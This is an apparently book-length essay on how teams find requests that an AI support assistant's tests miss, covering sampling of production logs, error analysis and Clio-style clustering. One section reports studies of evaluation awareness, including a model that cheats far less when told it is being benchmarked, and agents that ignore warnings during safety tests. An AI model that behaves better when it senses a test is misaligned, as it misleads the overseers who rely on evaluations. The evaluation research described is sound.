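For a long time the best evidence on this question came from image recognition, where researchers had competed on the same test sets for almost a decade and many suspected overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, drawing new pictures from the original sources and copying the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. When they ran years' worth of published models on the new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

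They split each drop into three terms. The adaptivity gap is the difference in score between the old test set and fresh images of the same kind, and corresponds to the company's fall from 94 to 88. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images, and corresponds to the fall from 88 to 75.1. The third term is sampling error, which for 10,000 images was about one point either way, far too small to explain the drop.

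With a single model, nobody can separate overfitting from a difference in the images this way, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models had been tuned more on the same test set, so if overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost the most accuracy on the new images. They tended to lose slightly less. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of models hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones, so a small, unintended difference in how people had selected the images was probably enough to lower accuracy by more than ten points.

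That is strong evidence against overfitting as the main cause on ImageNet. I would not assume the same of a support assistant, because a prompt with a rule for each failing case is fitted much more closely to its test set than an image classifier is to its thousands of test images.

Mitra and Mahmud's tuned prompts, for instance, lost part of their gain on held-out examples. The stable ranking also depended on both ImageNet test sets containing the same classes of object. If a test set is missing intents, its ranking may not hold in production, because a new version can do better than the old one on the covered intents and worse on the others.

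Newer evidence on language models also points to the inputs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. An LLM judge counted instances of 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in production. The rates from the old conversations predicted the production rates to within a factor of about three on average, which is close, given that the rates spanned four orders of magnitude. But for the six categories most connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The public conversations were mostly short chats with little agentic work, and this gap reduced the accuracy of the predictions more than two or three years of drift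 in ordinary conversation did.

### The same questions under different conditions

A model can answer the same question differently in different settings. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the replies. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an API with no memory of any user. Nine prompts asked for recommendations and four came from benchmarks, two on medicine and two on ethics.

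Answers varied much more in people's own accounts than in tests without memory. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a user history and 35% of the time with real users. On one medical question, the models gave all four possible answers across users, including some that never appeared in the tests without memory.

Four benchmark questions are too few to estimate a loss of accuracy, and the researchers had deliberately picked ones whose answers already varied. A consumer app may also have different hidden instructions from the programming interface, so personal history may not explain the whole difference. To measure accuracy, they ran 514 benchmark questions with ten simulated users, adding either a user's past chats or a short profile to each question. Every Gemini 2.0 Flash run with a simulated user scored lower than every run without one. Both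 models are now old, but a team can still use the method by adding real or simulated customer histories to its existing test cases and checking whether the score changes.

Live use is also more repetitive than most tests. Thousands of customers ask for the same thing in slightly different words, whereas a test set may contain the request once. Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark around this, with 136 families that each contain one question and three close variants. The variants change the names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. They ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

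The ordinary score is the share of attempts that succeed. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right when it tries each of a family's four questions four times. If a model answers a question correctly in c of six runs, the chance that four of the six runs, drawn at random, are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A family's score is the product of its four questions' chances. One miss in six runs gives a question a chance of 5/15, which cuts the family's score to a third of what it would be without the miss.

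The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 86% on the stricter score. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon from 95.6% to 80.5%. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of failing, models would have got all 16 attempts right for only about 61% of families. The actual figure was higher because failures cluster on particular questions. On average across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time and half from questions it sometimes got right.

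A customer who asks once still faces the single-attempt rate, so the 86% is not a forecast of live success. It matters more for a task that needs many correct steps in a row, or for a promise that the assistant will always do something. The benchmark also overstates the problem for a text-based support desk, because its makers kept only questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

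Among the twelve best models, when a model failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly on every run. Passing one case is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass similar ones. The fresh cases in an overfitting check should include several for each intent, because a single test case barely covers an intent.

### Tests that make a model look worse

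A test score can be lower than the live result, although teams usually worry that it is too high. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this at OpenAI. They studied agents that run into a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and have to decide how to respond. They compared six models' success rates in safety evaluations with their rates in production situations that called for a comparable decision. All six did worse in the evaluations, some of them substantially.

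Simply telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their success, but naming the correct objective raised it substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the study, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when the researchers told it that the test checked respect for warnings, and 18% when they told it that the same test checked resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. A likely reason is that a model watching for planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it.

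The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. The comparison covers only six models and depends on how well the production situations matched the tests, which is partly a matter of judgement. The experiment with stated objectives doesn't depend on that match, because it changed only what the model was told.

Test conditions can also make a model look better than it is in production. For the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work and the author calls it very tentative, but a recognisable test would have made Fable 5.2 look far more honest than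 it was.

The direction of the error depends on its cause. Overfitting makes the test score too high. A test set that lacks some kinds of request usually does too, although the score could be too low if the missing requests were easy. Unrealistic test conditions can raise or lower the score, and developers don't always report which. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

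A small gap is therefore weaker evidence of a good test set than it looks. If overfitting added six points to the travel company's score and an artificial test setup removed six, the score would exactly match success on covered live traffic, and both faults would stay hidden. A low score can also mislead. If an assistant ignores warnings only in testing, its team may add a strict rule to the prompt to fix the problem, and that rule will affect every live conversation.

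A correction measured on one model does not carry over to the next. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI has observed that each new generation of its models recognises tests more often, so a new model may recognise a test that its predecessor treated as real work. If a model writes out its reasoning, the team can check how it interpreted each test case and replace the cases it misread with requests from the production log.

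## Sampling and reading production logs

The production log contains the requests that the test set lacks, but it is too long to read in full. If the travel company's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week, someone who reads 100 of them sees 1%, and how they choose those 100 determines which failures they can find. They read traces, which are full records of individual interactions, including tool calls. The tool calls matter because an assistant can confirm a new flight even after the booking system has returned an error.

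### Random samples and rare intents

In a uniform random sample, every request in the log has the same chance of selection, so the sample's percentages estimate those for all live traffic. After the six months of tuning, a random sample of 100 requests to the travel company would include about 30 with uncovered intents. About 25 of the 100 would fail, including 16 or 17 with uncovered intents. The 30 could easily be 22 or 38 by chance, but any number in that range should alarm a team with a 94% test score.

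Rare intents need a much larger sample. Suppose an intent makes up a share p of traffic. One random request has some other intent with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all have other intents with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the rare intent at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For that chance to reach 95%, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

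n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For an intent with 1% of traffic, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the team needs 299 requests. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. For the stranded hotel guests, who account for one request in 200, it would need 598. Each of these numbers is roughly 3/p.

| Random requests read | Chance of seeing a 5% intent | 1% intent | 0.1% intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
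| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 299 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 2,995 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

These chances are for one intent at a time. If ten different intents each make up 1% of traffic, 299 requests give only about a 60% chance of seeing all ten. A reader may also dismiss a single example as an oddity, so it may be better to sample enough requests to see several. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples of a 1% intent, the sample needs about 630 requests.

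### Splitting the log before sampling

A team can also divide the log into groups, called strata, and draw a set number of traces from each. If business accounts send 2% of the travel company's requests, a random sample of 100 traces would include about two from those accounts, while a stratified sample can include 20. Stratifying by feature can likewise increase the number of traces from a little-used part of the product. Limiting the number of traces per customer keeps a few heavy users from filling the sample.

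Conversation length is another common basis for choosing which logs to read. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of chats between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. Conversations in which the developers sounded unhappy averaged about ten turns, against about four for neutral ones, so reading long conversations is a good way to find problems. But a third of all conversations had only one message from the developer. A sample of long conversations would therefore leave out anyone who gave up after a single bad reply.

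Like test scores, percentages from a stratified sample need to be reweighted by each group's share of live traffic. Otherwise, a sample with too many long conversations, which fail more often, would overstate the live failure rate.

Strata also depend on what the log records. The log has a field for account type but none for an intent nobody has thought of. Software that groups requests by meaning can partly make up for the missing field.

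### Choosing traces by signs of trouble

Most of a random sample consists of conversations that went well, so teams look for signals that something went wrong.

| Signal | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Failures that annoyed someone enough to report them | Most other failures, including wrong answers that the customer believed |
| Rephrased request | Misunderstandings, while the customer is still trying | Customers who gave up after one reply |
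| Abandoned session | Customers who gave up, mixed with satisfied ones who simply left | Failures in conversations that ended politely |
| Hand-off to staff | Requests the assistant could not handle, often with a human answer attached | Confident wrong answers, and customers who never found a way to reach a person |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are scarce. The Google developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. People who rate replies also differ from those who don't. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were good, when the corrected figure was 83%. Unhappy users would have to rate about nine and a half times as often as happy ones to produce that difference. Users of that system also rated some types of interaction more than 28 times as often as others,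 so a sample of thumbs-down replies could entirely miss a type that users seldom rate.

Ratings sometimes skew positive. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, about 75% of ratings from October and November 2024 were positive. A correction for skew in one product's ratings may therefore be wrong for another's, but changes in one product's ratings over time can still be informative.

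Users may not report serious problems through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that some participants who had to report a potential harm or a technical fault skipped the buttons and looked for another route, especially if they saw the buttons as a simple vote. Anthropic finds that user feedback, including bug reports, skews towards severe issues. These findings are compatible if the worst complaints go to the bug tracker or the support inbox, so a team should read those too. Timing also helps. The automation company Zapier got more feedback by asking "Did this run do what you expected?" just after an agent finished, as Wilinski and Balocco (2025) recount in *Turning Fails into Features*.

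Customers' follow-up messages reveal more. In the Google study, a language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of messages, most of it negative, and its labels agreed with human ones in 75% of the cases checked. The model tended to mistake pasted error messages for anger until the researchers added a step to separate them.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 public chats by hand, counting corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing detail as negative feedback. In one of their two sources, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards contained some feedback, so filtering logs for any feedback would select nearly every long conversation. Automatic detection with GPT-4o mini, now an old model, found only about 36% of the messages with feedback. Praise can also mislead, because some of it came from users who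 were pleased that the model had complied with a harmful request.

The most ambiguous signal in the logs is a customer who stops replying. Intercom, which sells a support assistant called Fin, bills a conversation as resolved when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. Its staff confirmed this in reply to a complaint from bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. A customer who reads a useless answer and closes the window would meet that definition. The travel company could check some of these cases by looking in its own records to see whether the booking changed afterwards.

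In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) tested selecting traces by a combination of signals, including rephrasing, repeated replies, requests for a human, failed tool calls and thanks. They drew three samples of 100 traces from a benchmark of airline and retail support. Three annotators judged whether each trace gave a developer at least one plausible idea for an improvement, without knowing which sample it came from. They found such an idea in 54% of the random traces, 74% of those with at least ten user messages and 82% of those chosen by signals. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. On the airline tasks, all three methods scored between 86% and 96%, so careful selection gained little there.

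A language model played the customers in that benchmark, and real people may give up or complain differently. Chen and colleagues also warn that their signals miss answers that are fluent, unremarkable and wrong. The annotators judged whether a trace was useful, not whether it was new, so a team looking for uncovered intents could get 82 useful traces about problems it already knows.

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, recommend in their guide *AI Evals* that teams start with exploratory samples, rely more on signals as they learn how the product fails, and keep some random traces in every batch. For its first 100 traces, the travel company might take 60 at random, 20 from small customer groups, and 20 from hand-offs and abandoned sessions. It should calculate failure rates for live traffic from only the 60 random traces, because including the other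 40 would make the product look worse than it is.

### Failures that barely appear in the log

These methods all select from requests that people sent, and customers who leave stop sending them. Nam and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.15) between developers sounding unhappy in the first month and not coming back in the second. The study included only people with more than ten requests, a cut-off based on the median, to exclude those who were just trying the tool out. That is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it also excludes anyone who tried the assistant twice, got nowhere and never returned. Wilinski and Balocco suggest finding customers who left in the past seven days and reading their last interactions.

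Other customers stay but stop asking for things the assistant can't do. Suppose 1,000 customers want to change a flight each month and another 1,000 want to add a pet to a booking. The assistant handles flight changes but always fails at pet requests, and each month half of the customers who asked about pets stop asking. In the first month the log contains 1,000 of each request. By the sixth it contains 1,000 flight changes and about 31 pet requests, although just as many people still want to travel with a pet. A random sample from the sixth month would correctly show that pet requests are rare, but a team might wrongly conclude that few customers need them. Requests from new customers help reveal this hidden demand, because those customers haven't yet learned what the assistant can't do.

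The interface can also block a request before it reaches the log. If the chat window requires a booking number, a customer whose confirmation email never arrived can't start a conversation. If it doesn't accept photographs, customers can't send a picture of a damaged suitcase. Evidence of these requests may be in emails, phone notes or help-page searches. A forum poster in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) points out that Intercom withdraws the charge if a customer reopens the same conversation, but not if they email or phone three days later. Matching customer records across channels would reveal some of these failures.

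### Error analysis

Reading traces is more productive with a method such as error analysis, in which a reader notes what went wrong in each trace, sorts the notes into categories, and counts how many fall into each. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation. It borrows from grounded theory, which social scientists have used since the 1960s to build categories from their material instead of starting with a fixed list.

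The person reading the logs should know the product and its customers well, and should write a free-form note on anything that made the product less useful. Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed grading checklist first, because reviewers who are busy ticking items overlook problems outside the list. That risk is especially serious for intents the test set doesn't cover, since the team wrote its existing criteria with other requests in mind. The notes should include faults that have nothing to do with the model. For example, an assistant might say that an order has shipped but have no way to fetch a tracking link, which leaves the customer without one. The team can work out causes after deciding which problems matter.

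When several things go wrong in one trace, the usual advice is to note the first, since early mistakes often cause later ones. A walkthrough on How I AI includes a conversation from Nurture Boss, a company that makes an assistant for apartment rentals. A prospective tenant wrote, "Hello there. What's up to four month rent?" The assistant took this for a question about special offers when it should have asked what the person meant, and that misunderstanding led to the faults in its later replies.

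Next, the reader groups similar notes. At the travel company, "sent the refund form to a stranded guest" and "quoted baggage rules to someone whose medicine was in a lost bag" might both go under "answers an emergency with policy". A language model can draft the groups, but *Error analysis*, a guide from the logging software company Langfuse, recommends that a person check them and split any that combine different problems. The reader then labels every trace with the final categories and counts them.

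To find uncovered intents, the person reading the logs should also record what each customer wanted and whether the test set has a case for it, even when the conversation went well. The travel company's assistant succeeds on 45% of requests with uncovered intents, and error analysis alone would miss these because it covers only failures. Nobody would then add tests for them, and a later prompt change could break them without anyone noticing.

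### What Nurture Boss found

Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, describes working with Nurture Boss on its assistant. The team built a simple viewer that showed each conversation beside a space for notes. After annotating dozens of conversations, they saw that the assistant handled dates poorly. When people wrote things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now", it failed 66% of the time.

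The team kept the notes in a spreadsheet with one row per conversation. They used a language model to draft a list of common failures, then assigned each row to a category and counted the rows in each. Three categories accounted for over 60% of all problems: awkward conversation flow and missing context, failure to hand over to a person when necessary, and trouble with rescheduling. Fixing the problems they had found took several weeks.

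The team sorted the date mistakes by type, wrote tests for them and used those tests to measure progress. The success rate rose from 33% to 95%. This is a consultant's account of a successful project, and the 95% appears to be a score on tests that the team wrote and then worked to pass, so the success rate on live requests may have been lower. Even so, overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole 62-point rise. The team found the problem by reading logs, and a general measure such as a "helpfulness score" might never have revealed it. Husain has seen teams celebrate a 10% improvement in such a score while their users still struggled with basic tasks.

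### When to stop reading

*AI Evals* suggests starting with about 100 varied traces. A person annotates at least the first 30 without an AI agent, because its suggestions at that stage could bias what the person notices. The agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The review continues, past 100 traces if necessary, until new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing categories. Qualitative researchers call this point saturation.

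Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, automated the whole process. Their system reads traces in batches and stops after two consecutive batches each add fewer than a set number of new categories. On three benchmarks for which experts had each read about 500 traces, it recovered 73% to 91% of the experts' failure categories. It also found categories missing from the experts' lists, such as agents announcing a change of plan but never carrying it out. Its categories covered 58% to 88% of the experts' explanations of individual failures, depending on the benchmark, so it is better used alongside a human reader than alone.

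Saturation is also weaker evidence than it seems. An intent that makes up 1% of traffic has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random traces. A reader can go through the last 40 of those traces without needing a new category and still have missed several such intents. Saturation suggests that the list includes the common failures, but the share of traffic with unseen intents needs a separate estimate.

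Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual ones a week between cycles. A team with less time can spend half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. A team that reads 100 random traces every two weeks will have read 300 after six weeks, which gives it a 95% chance of having seen any particular intent that makes up 1% of traffic. For an intent that makes up 0.1%, reaching the same chance at that pace would take more than a year.

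## Grouping requests to find intents the tests never covered

Reading random samples is a slow way to find rare intents. Software can group every conversation in the log by what people ask for, which produces a list of groups short enough to read. If the team sorts its test cases into the same groups, any group with many conversations and no test case probably represents an intent the tests don't cover.

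### The pipeline

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) includes the prompts and many of the settings for the system Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude, so other teams can copy most of its steps.

A language model first summarises each conversation by answering a fixed question, such as what the user's overall request was. A message like "flying tmrw and i typed Jon not John will they let me on??" becomes "correct a misspelt name on a ticket". The question determines what the groups will have in common, so if the model were asked about the customer's mood, the later steps would group conversations by mood. Summaries also remove typos, greetings and differences in length, which could make two requests for the same thing look different.

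An embedding model then turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers. Developers train these models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Clio's embedding model produces 768 numbers per summary.

The team then clusters the vectors, which Clio does with the k-means algorithm. The team chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k points as centres. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum of squared distances, Σ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖², where cᵢ is the centre nearest to vector xᵢ.

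K-means returns k clusters even when the requests don't fall into k natural groups. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as more of a continuum than separate clumps, though k-means still worked surprisingly well for them. The borders between clusters are therefore partly arbitrary. If k is too small, two intents will share a cluster, and tests for one will seem to cover both. If k is too large, one intent will split into several clusters, and some of those may lack a test case only by chance.

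A language model then names each cluster. Clio gives it 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, and prompts it for a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside examples help the model avoid names like "Help with bookings", which would also fit many requests outside the cluster.

A large log can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds each cluster's name and description, groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to its best parent, and renames the parents to fit their contents. With L levels, n_base clusters at the bottom and n_top categories at the top, each level has (n_top/n_base)^(1/(L − 1)) times as many clusters as the one below it. For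 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, this ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 clusters.

Anthropic designed Clio to study usage, so checking a test set takes two more steps. First, the team runs each test case through the same summary prompt and embedding model as the live requests, and assigns it to the cluster with the nearest centre. The team uses the same prompt because test cases are often tidier than live requests, and embedding the raw text could separate the two by style. Then the team lists the clusters by traffic, with the number of test cases in each, and someone reads conversations from the large clusters that have no test cases.

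### Five clusters at the travel company

Suppose the travel company clusters one week's 10,000 conversations into five groups. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Cluster | Centre | Conversations | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the date of a flight | (2, 8) | 3,400 | 80 |
| Get a refund for a cancelled booking | (3, 3) | 2,450 | 90 |
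| Correct a misspelt name on a ticket | (5, 8) | 1,850 | 0 |
| Check baggage limits | (8, 7) | 1,200 | 29 |
| Get an invoice for a business trip | (6, 2) | 1,100 | 0 |

The test case "Move my flight to Friday" has the vector (2.3, 7.6). Its distance from the centre of the date-change cluster is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and its distance from the name-correction centre is √(2.7² + 0.4²) ≈ 2.7, so it counts as a test of date changes.

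The table contains only 199 of the company's 200 test cases. The other is a question about a loyalty scheme, with the vector (8, 3). Its nearest centre is the one for invoices, 2.2 away. Every test case has a nearest centre, even when the two are unrelated, so the team needs a cut-off. Without one, the invoice cluster would appear to have a test. If 95% of the invoice conversations lie within 1.2 of their centre, a test case 2.2 away should not count as a test of that cluster.

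The two clusters with no tests contain 2,950 conversations, or 29.5% of traffic. Name corrections are more common, but the company should check how often each kind of request fails before choosing where to start. Suppose samples suggest that 40% of name corrections and 78% of invoice requests fail. That is about 740 failures a week for name corrections and 860 for invoice requests, so the company should probably start with invoices.

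Intents the tests never covered account for 30% of conversations, but the clusters show only 29.5%. The difference comes from the stranded hotel guests, who start 50 conversations a week. Their messages mention a cancelled booking, so they are grouped into the refund cluster, which has more test cases than any other.

### Clio's privacy layers and accuracy

People tell Claude about their health, their work and their families, and they send far more messages than any staff could read. Anthropic therefore built Clio so that analysts see descriptions of clusters and never the conversations behind them. It has four layers of protection:

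- The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details, including names.
- Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The second condition matters because one person can have hundreds of conversations.
- The model that names the clusters has instructions to leave out private information.
- Another model rates each name and description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any that contain private information.

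Tamkin and colleagues don't state the minimum cluster size. They also withhold their values of k, because people coordinating abuse could use them to keep their activity too small to form its own cluster.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. A language model made those judgements, and it was right on 98% of 1,237 examples with known answers.

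Staff also checked the pipeline's accuracy by hand and found that 96% of 200 conversation summaries were accurate. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. In a test of the whole pipeline on 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 topics, compared with 5% expected from random guessing.

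But in the 94% test, Tamkin and colleagues gave Clio the 20 correct topics and had it sort its own small clusters into them, so the result is weak evidence that Clio would discover a topic nobody had listed. When Clio also had to come up with the topics, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An intent the tests never covered could easily go unnoticed in a category like that.

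Tamkin and colleagues estimated that grouping 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries, so cost is unlikely to stop anyone.

### Uses that other safeguards had missed

Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so checking them individually would not have flagged any. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

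Tamkin and colleagues also used the clusters to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was in a sample of 500,000, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged some CV advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

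A support team can make the same comparison with its own measures. If an LLM judge passes 95% of the replies in one cluster but a third of the customers in that cluster then ask for a human agent, the judge is probably too lenient on that kind of request. To investigate, the team needs to be able to read the conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy rating, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff.

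### What has followed Clio

Anthropic soon ran the system on a larger scale. *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (Axios, 2025) reported on a study of how people use Claude for work. The study began with about a million conversations from one week. In 2026, Anthropic published a similar analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

Outside researchers have now used it too. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They wrote the questions and received only clusters and counts. Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

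For the pilot, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

Others doubt that these protections are enough. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz extracted synthetic medical histories from a local copy of Clio in up to 65% of cases. *Urania* (2025) proposes an alternative that formally guarantees differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. Clio has no such guarantee because its privacy depends on how well its language models follow instructions.

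Stronger privacy rules make rare intents harder to find, because a rule that hides small groups of people also hides small groups of requests. So a company may want strict limits for widely shared reports and looser ones for the few staff who maintain its tests.

The question in the first step of the pipeline should allow "nothing" as an answer. If it demands a judgement about every conversation, Claude will supply one even when there is nothing to judge. For example, if the travel company asked "What went wrong for this customer?", it would get a log full of problems, many trivial or imaginary. In the pilot, Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading clusters.

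### Sorting requests into a fixed list

Many older chatbots used a classifier, a model trained to sort each request into one of a fixed list of intents. Such a system also has to recognise out-of-scope requests, which match nothing on the list. A team can look for gaps in a test set by using the intents its tests cover as the list, so that every out-of-scope request has an intent the tests don't cover.

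Grouping requests to find uncovered intents was hard in 2019. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) describes CLINC150, a dataset of 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 that fit none of them. Paid crowd workers wrote the requests. The out-of-scope requests, such as "How are my sports teams doing", resembled the others in style and often in topic.

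The paper tested three ways of catching the out-of-scope requests. One added a 151st category for them and trained the classifier on examples. Another rejected any request for which the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used a separate model to decide whether a request was in scope before classifying it.

BERT, then a leading language model, identified the right intent for 96.9% of in-scope requests when it had the extra out-of-scope category, but it recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope requests. A confidence threshold raised that share to 52.3%, and more out-of-scope training examples raised it to 59.2%. The highest share for any method was 66%, from a system that was less accurate on in-scope requests.

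Missed out-of-scope requests do extra harm in log analysis because the classifier assigns them to known intents. Of the travel company's 3,000 weekly requests with uncovered intents, a classifier with 40.3% recall would recognise 1,209 and assign the other 1,791 to intents that have tests. Even if it made no other errors, it would count 88% of traffic as covered, when the true figure is 70%.

Newer models do much better. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of CLINC150 intents but no training examples. They compared it with a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that they had trained on the dataset.

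| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known intents | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| Out-of-scope recall | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| Share of out-of-scope flags that were right | about 84% | about 98% |
| Median time per request | 981 ms | 2.4 ms |

The third row follows from their other figures. Haiku raised more false alarms, but a person searching for missing intents can dismiss a false alarm in seconds and will never see a request that the model missed. A one-second delay doesn't matter when processing a log, and the travel company would pay $2.50 a week at $0.25 per 1,000 requests. Haiku is a small model, so larger ones may do better. However, CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on it.

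A team that adds tests for new intents every month would have to keep retraining a classifier like RoBERTa, but with a language model it only has to edit the prompt. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 0% on the second because it could only output the labels it had learned. Haiku scored about 94% on both after reading each app's list of intents.

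An out-of-scope detector finds requests that match no known intent, but it doesn't show what they have in common. Clustering only those requests often works better than clustering the whole log, because common, well-tested requests no longer dominate the result. Evaluations of clustering don't always include such requests. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps CLINC150's out-of-scope requests in its evaluation and notes that two earlier papers on clustering with language models left them out.

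### Categories written by a language model

A third approach is to have a language model read a sample of the log and write the list of intents. Shah, White and colleagues did this at Microsoft in *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies* (2023). They gave 1,000 Bing Chat conversations to GPT-4 and asked for four to six categories, each with a description and examples. GPT-4 produced three versions, which two researchers merged into one list: information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure.

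People could not apply the list consistently at first. Two annotators labelled the same ten pieces of conversation and agreed on three. One tended to guess at users' motives, and took a plain question about state income tax as a sign that the user wanted to learn about the subject. After the researchers clarified the definitions and added examples of what did not belong in each category, the annotators agreed on 80%.

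The researchers then had people and GPT-4 label 124 new conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two annotators' labels had a kappa of 0.76. Shah and colleagues report 0.72 between GPT-4 and the human majority, although the labels in their table give about 0.66.

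In a second study, they built a new list from 500 Bing searches and 500 chat requests, and had GPT-4 apply it to about 17,000 more. People tended to use chat when they wanted to create something, learn or amuse themselves. Simple look-ups were split almost evenly between search and chat.

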